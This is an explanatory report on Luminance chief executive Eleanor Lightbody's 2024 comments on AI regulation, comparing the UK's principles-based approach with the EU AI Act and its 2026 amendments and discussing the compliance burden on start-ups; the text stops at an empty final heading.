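# Eleanor Lightbody on AI regulation in the UK and the EU

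## Who is Eleanor Lightbody, and how do the UK and EU regulate AI?

Eleanor Lightbody is the chief executive of Luminance, a company from Cambridge, England, whose artificial intelligence (AI) software helps businesses draft, negotiate and search contracts. Between May and November 2024, she spoke several times to journalists and a House of Lords committee about how the United Kingdom should regulate AI. The UK had no general AI law then and still has none. The European Union adopted one, the AI Act, in May 2024.

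### Lightbody and Luminance

Lightbody came to Luminance from Darktrace, a cybersecurity company that also began in Cambridge. According to MIT Technology Review's short biography, *Eleanor Lightbody*, she founded Darktrace's operations in Africa and later headed its industrial division worldwide. She became chief executive of Luminance in 2021 and still held the post on 29 September 2026, the date of a company announcement in LawFuel's *Law Technology* (2026). Two Cambridge academics, Adam Guthrie and Graham Sills, founded Luminance in 2015, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal AI start-up Luminance, backed by Slaughter and May, raises $75m*.

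The software helps to write contracts, negotiate them with the other side and analyse them after signature, the company said in LegalTechTalk's *Luminance Raises $75 Million in Series C Funding Round*. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, says it finds anomalies across large sets of documents, extracts data from them and answers questions about them. Lawyers at Featurespace, a fraud-prevention company, used Luminance to work out what old contracts still committed the company to, and its engineers and support staff used it to look up the service levels they owed to clients. By Luminance's own account, this replaced weeks of research with instant answers.

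In June 2026 the company announced Luna Crescent, a model built for contracts, in a press release that appears in LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026). Luna Crescent is a specialist model, which means it was built or adapted for one field. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task, and EU law has separate rules for it. Both kinds can hallucinate, meaning they present false output as fact. The notorious example in legal work is an invented court case.

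Lightbody has raised most of Luminance's money. The company announced a $40 million round in April 2024, when its recurring revenue had grown fivefold in two years, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini. Point72 Private Investments led a $75 million round on 18 February 2025, the latest that Sacra lists. Sacra estimates the total raised at about $165 million, while *Luminance*, an entry in Stanford CodeX's legal technology directory, gives $138 million. Luminance had more than 700 customers by the 2025 round, including AMD, Hitachi, Rolls-Royce and Lamborghini, according to Legal IT Insider's *Luminance raises $75m in Series C funding*. The London law firm Slaughter and May is an investor and an early design partner.

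Luminance is therefore a scale-up, a young company that has a working product and is growing fast. Lightbody has a stake in regulation, since rules on legal AI would bind Luminance and its competitors. With this much money in the market, companies have a reason to exaggerate how much AI their products use or what that AI can do, which the industry calls AI washing.

### The UK: principles for existing regulators

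British policy rests on a white paper, a government statement of intent that does not itself change the law. The Conservative government published it in March 2023 under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against a general AI law and against a new AI regulator. They drew up five principles instead and asked the regulators that already supervise each part of the economy to apply them:

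- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible for it should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when an organisation uses AI and, in as much detail as the risk warrants, how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in markets.
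- **Accountability and governance.** Identifiable people should answer for what an AI system does.
- **Contestability and redress.** Anyone whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

A regulator interprets the principles for its own field, issues guidance and enforces the law with the powers it already has. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority banks and insurers, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency medical devices. In the white paper's example, a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps to diagnose patients.

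The white paper's principles have no statutory force. If a company breaches one, such as fairness, a regulator can act only if the company has also broken an existing law, for example on data protection or discrimination. Ministers expected to later place a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but no such duty has followed.

This arrangement differs from sector-specific rules, which Lightbody calls a "verticalized" approach, although both leave each field to people who know it. Sector-specific rules are written separately for each field and can be binding. The UK already has some, such as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets out who is responsible when a car drives itself. The white paper offered no comparable statute for AI in legal work or in most other fields.

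Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The regulation would probably not have covered a maker of contract software. The King's Speech that month, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in cautious terms but listed no AI bill. Lightbody was among the executives who commented on the speech.

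The government then shifted its emphasis to growth. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, fifty recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford considered the UK's light regulation an advantage over stricter jurisdictions and advised ministers to preserve it. Ministers took up the plan and did not introduce the bill on powerful models. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. Almost two years after Labour's promise, the UK was still using the 2023 principles as its framework.

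### The EU: one law for every sector

The AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that a single set of rules covers AI in all sectors. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the Council adopted the text on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

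The Act's rules are risk-based, meaning they are stricter for more dangerous uses of AI. Most AI systems carry no duties under the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that share at 85% when it prepared its proposal, and it repeats the figure in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The duties fall mainly on providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and on deployers, who use one in their work. For example, a company that writes CV-screening software is a provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

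The Act bans the nine practices at the top of the scale, according to the European Commission's overview. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

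High-risk systems rank below banned ones, and companies may sell them only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk if it is a product that EU law already regulates and the Act lists in Annex I, such as some medical software, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and the courts. The courts entry includes AI that helps to prepare rulings, but Annex III does not name contract software.

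The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* sets out the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The provider must assess and reduce risks, control the quality of the data, keep logs and technical documentation, and design the system so that a human can oversee it. Before the first sale, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements through a procedure the Act calls a conformity assessment. For some systems, an independent body must carry out the assessment. Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign a competent person to oversee it.

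A third group of systems faces only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately because other companies build them into many different products. Their providers must document how the models work, pass information to the companies that build on them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that may pose "systemic" risks, such as help with large-scale cyberattacks, must also test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

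The maximum fines are high. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces the provision:

- for a banned practice, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover;
- for a breach of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency, €15 million or 3%;
- for giving the authorities false or misleading information, €7.5 million or 1%.

The maximum fine is the higher figure in each pair, or the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore pay up to €70 million for a banned practice. The Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose models, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover.

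The EU AI Act can still apply to British companies after Brexit. *Article 2*, in the amended version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside it. Lamborghini is an Italian company, so Luminance is very likely a provider under the Act, regardless of UK law.

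### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The EU has since postponed the heaviest part of the law. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities, and the burden on companies had turned out heavier than expected. These are the dates now in force, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended text:

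| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; measures to teach staff about AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; marking of output by generative systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
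| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products in Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |

Lewis Silkin notes that the delay leaves the underlying high-risk obligations in place and that companies need considerable time to prepare for them. The original Act already favoured early sellers by generally exempting high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date from these obligations until their design changes significantly. Lightbody made her remarks in 2024, before everything in the table, when nobody had any experience of complying with the Act.

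### The same product under both systems

In Britain, a company that sells software for sorting job applications owes no special duty merely because the software uses AI. The five principles are guidance, and the binding rules come from older laws that apply to what the software does. If the company mishandles personal data, the Information Commissioner can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If an employer uses the software and it discriminates, a rejected applicant can take the employer to a tribunal under the Equality Act 2010.

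In the EU, data protection and discrimination law also apply, and the software's intended purpose is enough to bring it under the AI Act. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, so from 2 December 2027 the provider will have to complete a conformity assessment and register the system before selling it, even if it has never harmed anyone. National authorities will enforce these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

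The UK and EU differ most in how they regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the AI Office, a body within the Commission, has had the power to demand documents from the providers of these models, order corrections and impose fines. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests such models, but it depends on the developers' cooperation and has no power to penalise them.

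## Does Lightbody prefer the UK approach to the EU AI Act?

Lightbody does not appear to have said publicly that she prefers the UK approach. Only one of her remarks from 2024 names the EU AI Act, and in it she complains about how long the law took. She said more about the UK, but she asked for separate legislation for each field at a time when ministers had chosen principles without legal force.

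### What Lightbody said in 2024

Verdict, a business technology site, interviewed Lightbody just before the AI summit in Seoul, which opened on 21 May 2024. Asked what stood in the way of AI regulation in the UK, she said that the technology was complex and moved fast, and that the country should see this as an opportunity. She said the UK had to be "starting to draft legislation now" if it wanted to lead. She cited the EU as a warning, because its Act "took years to draft, and it still has not been passed". She wanted the government, academics and AI companies to write "agile, pro-innovation regulation" together.

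Her remark about the EU stayed true for about a day. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and the Council adopted it on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. Three years and a month is slow, but the outcome had been in little doubt for months. The European Parliament had voted for the agreed text on 13 March 2024, which left only the Council's approval, according to the law firm Sidley's *One Step Closer* (2024). Someone who learned of the Act from the interview could have thought it was stuck.

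In *Reflections on the AI Seoul Summit*, a question-and-answer piece published on Luminance's website nine days after the Council's vote, Lightbody (2024) asked governments for "more than just intent". She wanted concrete guidelines, and frameworks with timelines and clear actions that a company like hers could take. She also called for "a verticalized approach to legislation", because a single approach for so many kinds and uses of AI "just isn't possible nor effective". The piece does not mention the EU Act, but the Act had just given companies a timetable of the sort she wanted, with transition periods of 6 to 36 months.

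Her next statement came on 17 July 2024, the day of the King's Speech, in *King's Speech*, a news item on the British technology site UKTN. She warned that "one-size-fits-all" rules could prove "rigid" and, because the technology changes so fast, soon fall out of date. It is not obvious what she was warning against, because the government promised in the speech only to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that month, had earlier described a "statutory code" that would make AI developers share safety test data with the government. Requirements for a handful of developers would not be one-size-fits-all, so her comment makes more sense as advice about a bill nobody had yet seen than as an objection to Labour's plan.

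UKTN introduced Lightbody's quotation with a sentence about fears that binding rules could stifle innovation, but that was the journalist's framing. In the quotation, she objects to uniform rules and doesn't criticise binding ones.

Two other appearances that year add little on the EU. According to the summary of UKTN's podcast *The possibilities and perils of legal sector AI adoption*, she wants flexible regulation that caters to different sectors. In November she gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In the transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), she asks for "agility" in regulation and for start-ups to have a voice when governments write rules. She did not compare the UK with the EU there either.

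### How her position differs from UK policy

Lightbody and the UK government agreed that the rules for AI should depend on where people use it, and she adopted the government's label, "pro-innovation". But she asked for legislation with a timetable, while the government gave existing regulators five principles and no new law.

Defenders of the government's choice have a reasonable case. Fraser Raleigh, of the public affairs firm SEC Newgate, told Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* that the regime had not held back adoption, mainly because the government had worked through existing regulators. Others quoted there sound more like Lightbody. Jane Smith, of the analytics company ThoughtSpot, saw little incentive to follow principles that were not backed by legal obligations or sanctions. Mark Pestridge, of the data-centre company Telehouse Europe, valued the chance to test a framework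 before legislating. But he said many boards were pausing large projects until they knew how the UK, EU and US would diverge or align, and he asked regulators for practical guidance and "a timetable for legislation".

The UK was closer to what Lightbody wanted in leaving each field to its own regulator, but the EU was closer in having binding rules with dates, so neither system matched her requests better overall.

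### The argument for sector-specific rules

Lightbody never set out her reasoning in full, but her statements suggest an argument like this:

1. Uses of AI differ in what can go wrong and who gets hurt.
2. One set of rules cannot fit uses that differ so much.
3. Lawmakers should therefore write the rules sector by sector.

The risks of AI differ by use. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, while a contract tool can miss a clause that costs a company money. Navrina Singh, founder of the AI governance company Credo AI, made the same point in Fortune in May 2025 when asked what Britain could learn from the EU's experience. "You can't have a peanut butter approach," she said, meaning one spread evenly over everything, and she recommended focusing on particular uses. But she also saw a "massive need" for common standards, which separate sector laws would make harder to achieve.

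The claim that one set of rules cannot fit every case is too strong. Negligence law covers both surgeons and scaffolders because it requires them to take reasonable care, and courts decide what that means in an operating theatre or on a building site. Data protection law also applies across the whole economy. But a single set of detailed rules, such as one accuracy threshold for every AI system, may well fail.

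Even with that repair, the conclusion does not follow. A hospital may use AI to read scans and to plan cleaners' shifts, which carry very different risks even though they belong to the same sector. Recruitment software does much the same job in a hospital, a bank and a supermarket. If the problem is that uses differ, lawmakers could classify AI by use instead of by sector.

Her point about speed is a separate argument. Rules go out of date even when they cover a single sector, so the pace of AI is a reason to make rules quick to change, whatever they cover. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) share her worry. They expect many uncertainties in enforcing a law that treats AI as one technology across many sectors, and they think the pace of AI makes these harder to manage. They want the authorities to learn quickly as they apply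 the Act, and do not propose breaking it up.

### Is the EU Act one-size-fits-all?

In one sense, the EU AI Act is plainly a single, broad law. Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, says in Biometric Update's *Single solution for regulating AI unlikely as laws require flexibility and context* that the EU chose an "omnibus approach" to leave few loopholes, and that sector laws continue to apply alongside it. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the Act takes its structure from European product safety law and assigns AI systems to risk tiers.

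Those tiers make the phrase misleading as a description of what companies must do. Contract software is not on the high-risk list, so its makers do not face the same duties as a company that sells software for screening job applicants.

The phrase fits better within the high-risk tier. Providers of recruitment software and exam-marking software must meet the same list of requirements, including human oversight. They must also take the system's intended purpose into account, so the right kind of oversight can differ between the two. But someone still has to work out how it should differ, and the technical standards meant to help were late.

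*The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, which Brighteye Ventures produced with Mazzini, also criticises the Act for assuming "a one-size-fits-all level of responsibility", but this criticism concerns the size of companies, not the variety of AI.

The 2026 changes give Lightbody's warning some support. Lawmakers had to postpone the high-risk duties before most of them took effect. They also gave sector law a larger role. The Commission can now limit the Act's application where the rules for medical devices, toys, lifts or watercraft already contain similar requirements for AI. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission may instead add AI requirements under the EU's machinery regulation, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service.

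The word "rigid" is harder to defend. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* dates the Commission's proposal for the changes to 19 November 2025. The changes were in force eight months later, which is quick for an EU law. The same study argues that simplifying the Act should mean more precise regulation and clearer responsibilities, not deregulation. That supports improving one shared law rather than replacing it with many separate ones.

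### The example of self-driving cars

Lightbody's favourite example was the autonomous vehicle. She told Verdict that the biggest obstacle to such vehicles was the legal and insurance framework, "not the technology". This somewhat understated the technology's problems. In October 2023 California had suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But her example shows that she did not oppose regulation as such, since the obstacle she described was a lack of suitable law.

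Parliament supplied one that week, when the Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024). The Act requires a self-driving vehicle to be as safe as a "careful and competent human driver", according to UKTN's *AV Bill becomes law as government teases 2026 for self-driving cars* (2024). A company is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat is not responsible for an accident that happens while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car issues a valid alert. A 2018 Act had already settled part of the insurance question by requiring the insurer to pay the victim of a crash that a self-driving car causes and allowing it to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also restricts misleading marketing, according to Pinsent Masons'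 *British industry must engage as self-driving car law is passed* (2024).

Hardly any of this would make sense for contract software, which involves no drivers or roads, and to that extent the example supports her. It is weaker evidence that sector laws arrive quickly. The Act is based on a review that the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart began in 2018, with recommendations following in January 2022, according to the Law Commission's *The Automated Vehicles Bill has completed its passage through Parliament* (2024). The bill then took only six months to pass. Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* (2024) attributes this partly to the government's deliberate choice to leave key details to later regulations, so that it could adapt them to a fast-moving field. In June 2025 ministers said they expected the whole Act to be in effect in the second half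 of 2027, about nine years after the review began.

The EU also has different rules for cars and contract software, the two technologies Lightbody compared. The AI Act applies across sectors, but it leaves cars mostly to sector law. Article 2 keeps most of the Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to motor vehicles. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes rules under the EU's vehicle approval laws. The EU has had technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, but member states largely decide who may operate them and who pays after a crash. Germany, for instance, passed its own law on autonomous driving in 2021.

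### Objections to sector-specific rules

General-purpose models are the hardest case. Suppose a recruiter, a bank and a hospital all use products built on one model that treats people with foreign names less favourably. Three regulators might each find a fault in the product they examine, but perhaps none would have authority over the company that trained the model. Louise McCormack, an AI consultant at the identity-verification company Daon, told Computer Weekly that general-purpose AI "does not respect the boundaries of traditional regulators".

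The best reply is to divide the work, as Petr Baudis, co-founder of the document-processing company Rossum, suggested in the same article. He argued that existing regulators could manage the concerns of their own sectors for now, provided that someone clearly separated ordinary risks from "society-wide" ones that need central action. The EU Act already has separate rules for general-purpose models, and Labour's 2024 plan dealt almost entirely with such models. Lightbody's statements don't rule out this division. She told Verdict that Big Tech companies "can't be expected to mark their own homework", though she was talking about who should be heard at summits.

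Some also doubt whether UK regulators can oversee AI. Darren Jones, a Treasury minister in the Labour government, had told UKTN that existing regulators "don't have the capacity" to do so and lack formal coordination. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed a central AI Authority, made a similar complaint in the House of Lords. He said the UK has put the burden on regulators that lack the capacity, expertise and apparently the enforcement tools to carry it (Holmes, 2026, *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*). Critics quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *UK AI regulation all eyes no hands* say the government has built up its ability to watch for AI risks without taking the powers to prevent them.

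Some of this supports Lightbody's view, since sector legislation could supply the missing powers. A horizontal law also doesn't create expertise by itself, as the EU's delays in setting up national authorities show. But a dozen regulators would each have to hire people who understand AI, while a central body could share its experts among them. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* reported that the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended a more centralised system if sector regulators failed to promote innovation sufficiently. Holmes favoured centralising for a different reason, because he worried that they might fail to regulate.

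The remaining difficulty is gaps between regulators, and Luminance is a good example. Lightbody told the Lords committee that the company had built a specialist model for a very specific application but that "the reach of what we are doing is horizontal". The logistics company DHL and the chipmaker AMD both use its software for contracts. A rule for law firms would miss much of that use, and it would be odd to cover contract software in a rule for logistics companies. Lawmakers could regulate contract software wherever people use it, but that is regulation by use, which is the EU's method for most of its high-risk list. They could also pass a short general law to cover whatever the sector rules leave out. Either would be a sensible amendment to Lightbody's proposal, but would bring it closer to the EU Act than her phrase "one-size-fits-all" suggests.

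### A colleague's criticism of the Act

At Luminance, it was Jaeger Glucina, the managing director and chief of staff, who directly criticized the EU Act, in TechNative's *How better AI regulation can supercharge UK growth*. The article discusses the Act as a proposal and appears to date from 2023. Glucina called the EU's approach "well-reasoned" but objected to the "rigidity" of its categories, which Glucina thought could not account for dangerous uses that might emerge years later. Glucina argued that the UK should take "a more adventurous, forward-thinking stance".

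This overstates the problem. Even the Commission's original proposal let it add new high-risk uses without a new law, as long as they fell within the areas already on the list. Lawmakers do have to amend the Act to add a use in an entirely new area or a new ban, as they did in 2026 to add the ninth ban.

Glucina also thought it unrealistic to expect an AI system to explain how it reached its output. That criticism applies to the UK approach too, because explainability is one of the white paper's principles. Some of Lightbody's later comments resemble the article, including her objection to one-size-fits-all rules. But she has not publicly adopted its criticism of the Act's categories, and sharing an employer with Glucina does not show that she agrees with it.

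### No later comparison

Lightbody is not known to have compared the two systems in 2025 or 2026. Amplitude's *Meet the Next Gen Builder*, an undated summary of a later podcast interview, covers trustworthy legal AI but not UK or EU regulation.

The UK debate has meanwhile moved towards the most powerful models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The government is still not considering a general AI law. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). In May 2024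 Lightbody had wanted the UK to lead by legislating early.

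## Would lighter rules help AI start-ups and keep them in Britain?

Lighter rules would probably do little to help AI start-ups or keep them in Britain. Britain has no general AI law to lighten, and the companies that might leave complain mostly about other things. Lightbody said in 2024 that new rules are harder on small companies than on large ones, and some evidence supports her. But her testimony to a House of Lords committee that November was mainly about investors, visas and British attitudes to success.

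### Why small companies find new rules harder

Lightbody told Verdict that larger AI companies may be able to adjust quickly to regulation but that smaller ones may not. In her piece on the Seoul summit, she added that this would put small companies behind from the start. She gave no figures or examples, but one reason would be that much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. Someone has to read the law, take legal advice and write the procedures, which takes about as long for a company with ten customers as for one with ten thousand. The larger company also already has a legal department.

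Lightbody wanted governments to involve start-ups and scale-ups in writing the rules. She did not ask for an exemption for small companies, or for weaker rules in general. She argued that Big Tech companies can't "mark their own homework", so governments should hear all sides and weigh advice according to who gives it. Her argument is sound, and it also applies to Luminance, an established maker of contract software that could benefit from rules it can afford to follow but a newcomer can't.

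Consulting small companies also does not by itself lower their fixed costs. It helps only if they use the consultation to get something, such as a shorter form or a later deadline. A start-up with two founders can rarely spare one to attend, so the small companies that take part will tend to be the larger ones.

### What Lightbody told the Lords

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted to know why British AI and creative technology companies so often fail to grow large. On 19 November 2024 it questioned Lightbody alongside Antony Berg of Speechmatics, which makes speech recognition software; Barney Hussey-Yeo of Cleo, a money-management app; and James Smith of Human Native AI, a marketplace for training data. *Scaling up* (2024) is the transcript of that session.

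Only one of Lightbody's answers dealt directly with regulation. Baroness Wheatcroft asked whether the government could do anything about regulation to help AI companies grow. Lightbody began by echoing "the two points that we have just heard", most likely Berg's complaints that tax relief for research kept changing and had needlessly complicated criteria. She then added two more points, agility and a "share of voice" for small companies. She said governments often consult "some of the Big Four or whoever" and should also hear from two-person start-ups coming out of Cambridge and Oxford. She did not name an AI rule that she wanted to remove.

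Lightbody said that Luminance received five offers while raising its 2024 round, four from American venture capital firms and one from a British firm. The Americans attracted her because of their contacts and their experience of building billion-dollar companies. The Bishop of Leeds asked whether the four-to-one ratio simply reflected the size of the US economy. Lightbody replied that it partly did, but that Americans also had more appetite for growth and risk. Baroness Harding put the US economy at ten times the size of Britain's. By that measure, one British offer in five is more than size alone would predict, though a single fundraising round is too little evidence to settle the question.

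Lightbody also thought Britain celebrates its successes too little. Visa had just agreed to buy Featurespace, a fraud-prevention company, for what she understood to be $1 billion, and she had seen the sale in the national headlines only once. In the US, she said, founders who sell their companies go on to mentor the next generation. She wanted the British government to help by introducing growing companies to established ones.

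One of Lightbody's complaints was about the rigid rules of a subsidy, rather than AI regulation. The Future Fund, a pandemic scheme, matched private investment in young companies with public money. Lightbody said that Luminance was probably just what the fund was looking for, but that the make-up of the company's shareholders ruled it out. She pointed out that Luminance's growth over the next two years would have made it a great investment.

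Visas were another obstacle. Asked whether Britain needed a faster visa system for skilled workers, she answered "Absolutely". Many of the graduates Luminance wants to hire from British universities are not British citizens, and she called employing them laborious and costly. Immigration rules are the clearest case in her evidence of lighter rules helping an AI company.

Lightbody used Darktrace, her former employer, as an example of what can happen after a company lists in London. It floated there in 2021, and the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in October 2024. She said that the buyer had paid double what Darktrace was worth on the London Stock Exchange, which is an overstatement unless she meant the flotation price. Thoma Bravo offered the equivalent of 620p a share, compared with 250p at the flotation and about 517p just before the deal. Her argument still holds, because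 directors who owe their shareholders a return will struggle to refuse a high bid wherever the company is listed.

Baroness Gustafsson, who co-founded and led Darktrace, gave much the same account three weeks later, when she was investment minister. Wheatcroft asked her why the company had to sell. According to the committee's *Scaling up* transcript of 10 December 2024, she answered that private equity had offered more than Darktrace was valued at on the public markets, and she did not mention regulation.

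Although the US was Luminance's most important market, Lightbody called it a competitive advantage to keep the company's technology and research team in Cambridge, where it hires straight from the university.

### Barney Hussey-Yeo's attack on regulators

Hussey-Yeo criticised regulation more harshly than anyone else that day, and Lightbody did not repeat his criticisms. He said that British regulators have complete authority and no incentive to take risks, and that this kills innovation. He mainly criticised the Financial Conduct Authority. If it forbids a product, he said, the company is finished in the whole country, whereas in the US power is divided between the states and the federal government. He blamed regulation for driving out the founder of Revolut, a financial app that had struggled to get a British banking licence.

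These complaints are about financial regulation, which Cleo faces because it handles people's money, so repealing every rule on AI would not resolve them. Lightbody's phrase "the two points" could conceivably refer to Hussey-Yeo's suggestions to reward regulators for taking risks and to subject them to checks and balances, but Berg had spoken since then. Even if Lightbody did mean those suggestions, she would be endorsing two reforms and not the rest of Hussey-Yeo's attack.

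At the end of the session the chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Hussey-Yeo why he stayed in Britain. He said that researchers cost a third of what they do in San Francisco and that capital gains tax is lower. He did not mention Britain's light regulation of AI.

Smith's complaint concerns AI more directly. He said nobody could tell whether training a model on copyrighted work broke British law, and that large technology companies had told him privately that this made them hesitate to invest in data centres. A new statute could end that uncertainty, which would remain if the law were left alone.

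### What the EU Act costs a small company

The best-known estimates of the cost of the EU Act date from 2021, when the Commission proposed it. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. These figures come from a model of how long each task should take, not a survey of companies that had done the work.

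They also leave out the item that matters most to a start-up, the quality management system that the Act requires of a provider of high-risk systems. This means written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and so on. The study behind the Commission's proposal estimated that creating one from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. Even €193,000 is almost a tenth of annual sales for a company that sells €2 million a year, but only about 0.01% for one that sells €2 billion. A manufacturer of that size probably has such a system already. If the estimates are roughly right, Lightbody's claim is correct for high-risk systems.

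The Bertelsmann Stiftung study of simplification covers what companies expected in autumn 2025, though it has no comparable figures. Its researchers interviewed 15 companies and civil society groups and held a workshop with 15 participants. Small firms described more strain than larger ones. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana, said that a start-up making high-risk products needs a regulatory officer from its first day. At Tiplu, which makes medical software, the head of compliance had spent about a year and a half working out the Act with a machine-learning developer who happened to be interested in regulation.

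The researchers chose participants for variety, so the sample cannot show how common these problems are. The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, supported the work. Nobody had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties. Some of the testimony is also hard to reconcile. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, called compliance virtually impossible for smaller firms, but she also said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that Empion already documented its systems as a matter of good engineering. She said that the Act was about a thousand pages long, while the official English text has 144 pages.

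Some of the burden reaches small companies through their customers. Tiplu's tool for writing medical letters is not a medical device, yet hospitals had begun to ask suppliers in tenders to promise that a product meets every legal requirement that may apply, now and in future. Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, trusted Adobe and Microsoft to take their obligations seriously but saw "major deficits" among smaller suppliers. Nervous buyers can therefore hurt a start-up even when the Act places almost no duties on its product. Luminance could face this problem because it sells to large companies with careful legal departments, even though contract software is not on the high-risk list.

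Most interviewees wanted help with the Act and did not want to reopen it. They asked for clear guidance, ready-made templates and one office to call. Lightbody made a similar request for concrete guidelines.

### Relief for small companies

The EU Act already makes several allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). EU law defines these as firms with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or assets of up to €43 million.

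- **Sandboxes.** A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a system under an authority's supervision. SMEs get priority and normally pay nothing, and a company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith escapes fines under the Act.
- **Fines.** Because of the lower cap for SMEs, a company with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most 3% of it, or €150,000, for breaching the high-risk duties, where a large company could pay €15 million or more.
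- **Paperwork.** SMEs may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the bodies that assess high-risk systems must take a company's size into account when they set fees.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus extended several of these measures to small mid-caps, the next size up from SMEs, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that growing companies had previously lost this support as soon as they outgrew the SME limits.

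The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties by a year or more, as *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* sets out. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave Brussels more time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry groups thought the EU's wider deregulation was going too slowly, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

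Extra time helps a small company more than a large one, even though, as Raposo rightly says, a later deadline leaves the eventual duties in place. A legal technology firm told the Bertelsmann researchers that it was counting on the technical standards to spare it huge legal bills, but that the standards would arrive too late for the original deadline. Once they are available, a start-up can follow a checklist instead of paying a lawyer to interpret the law. The delay is less helpful to companies that prepared early, since they have already spent money that their competitors can now put off spending.

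### Selling from Britain into the EU

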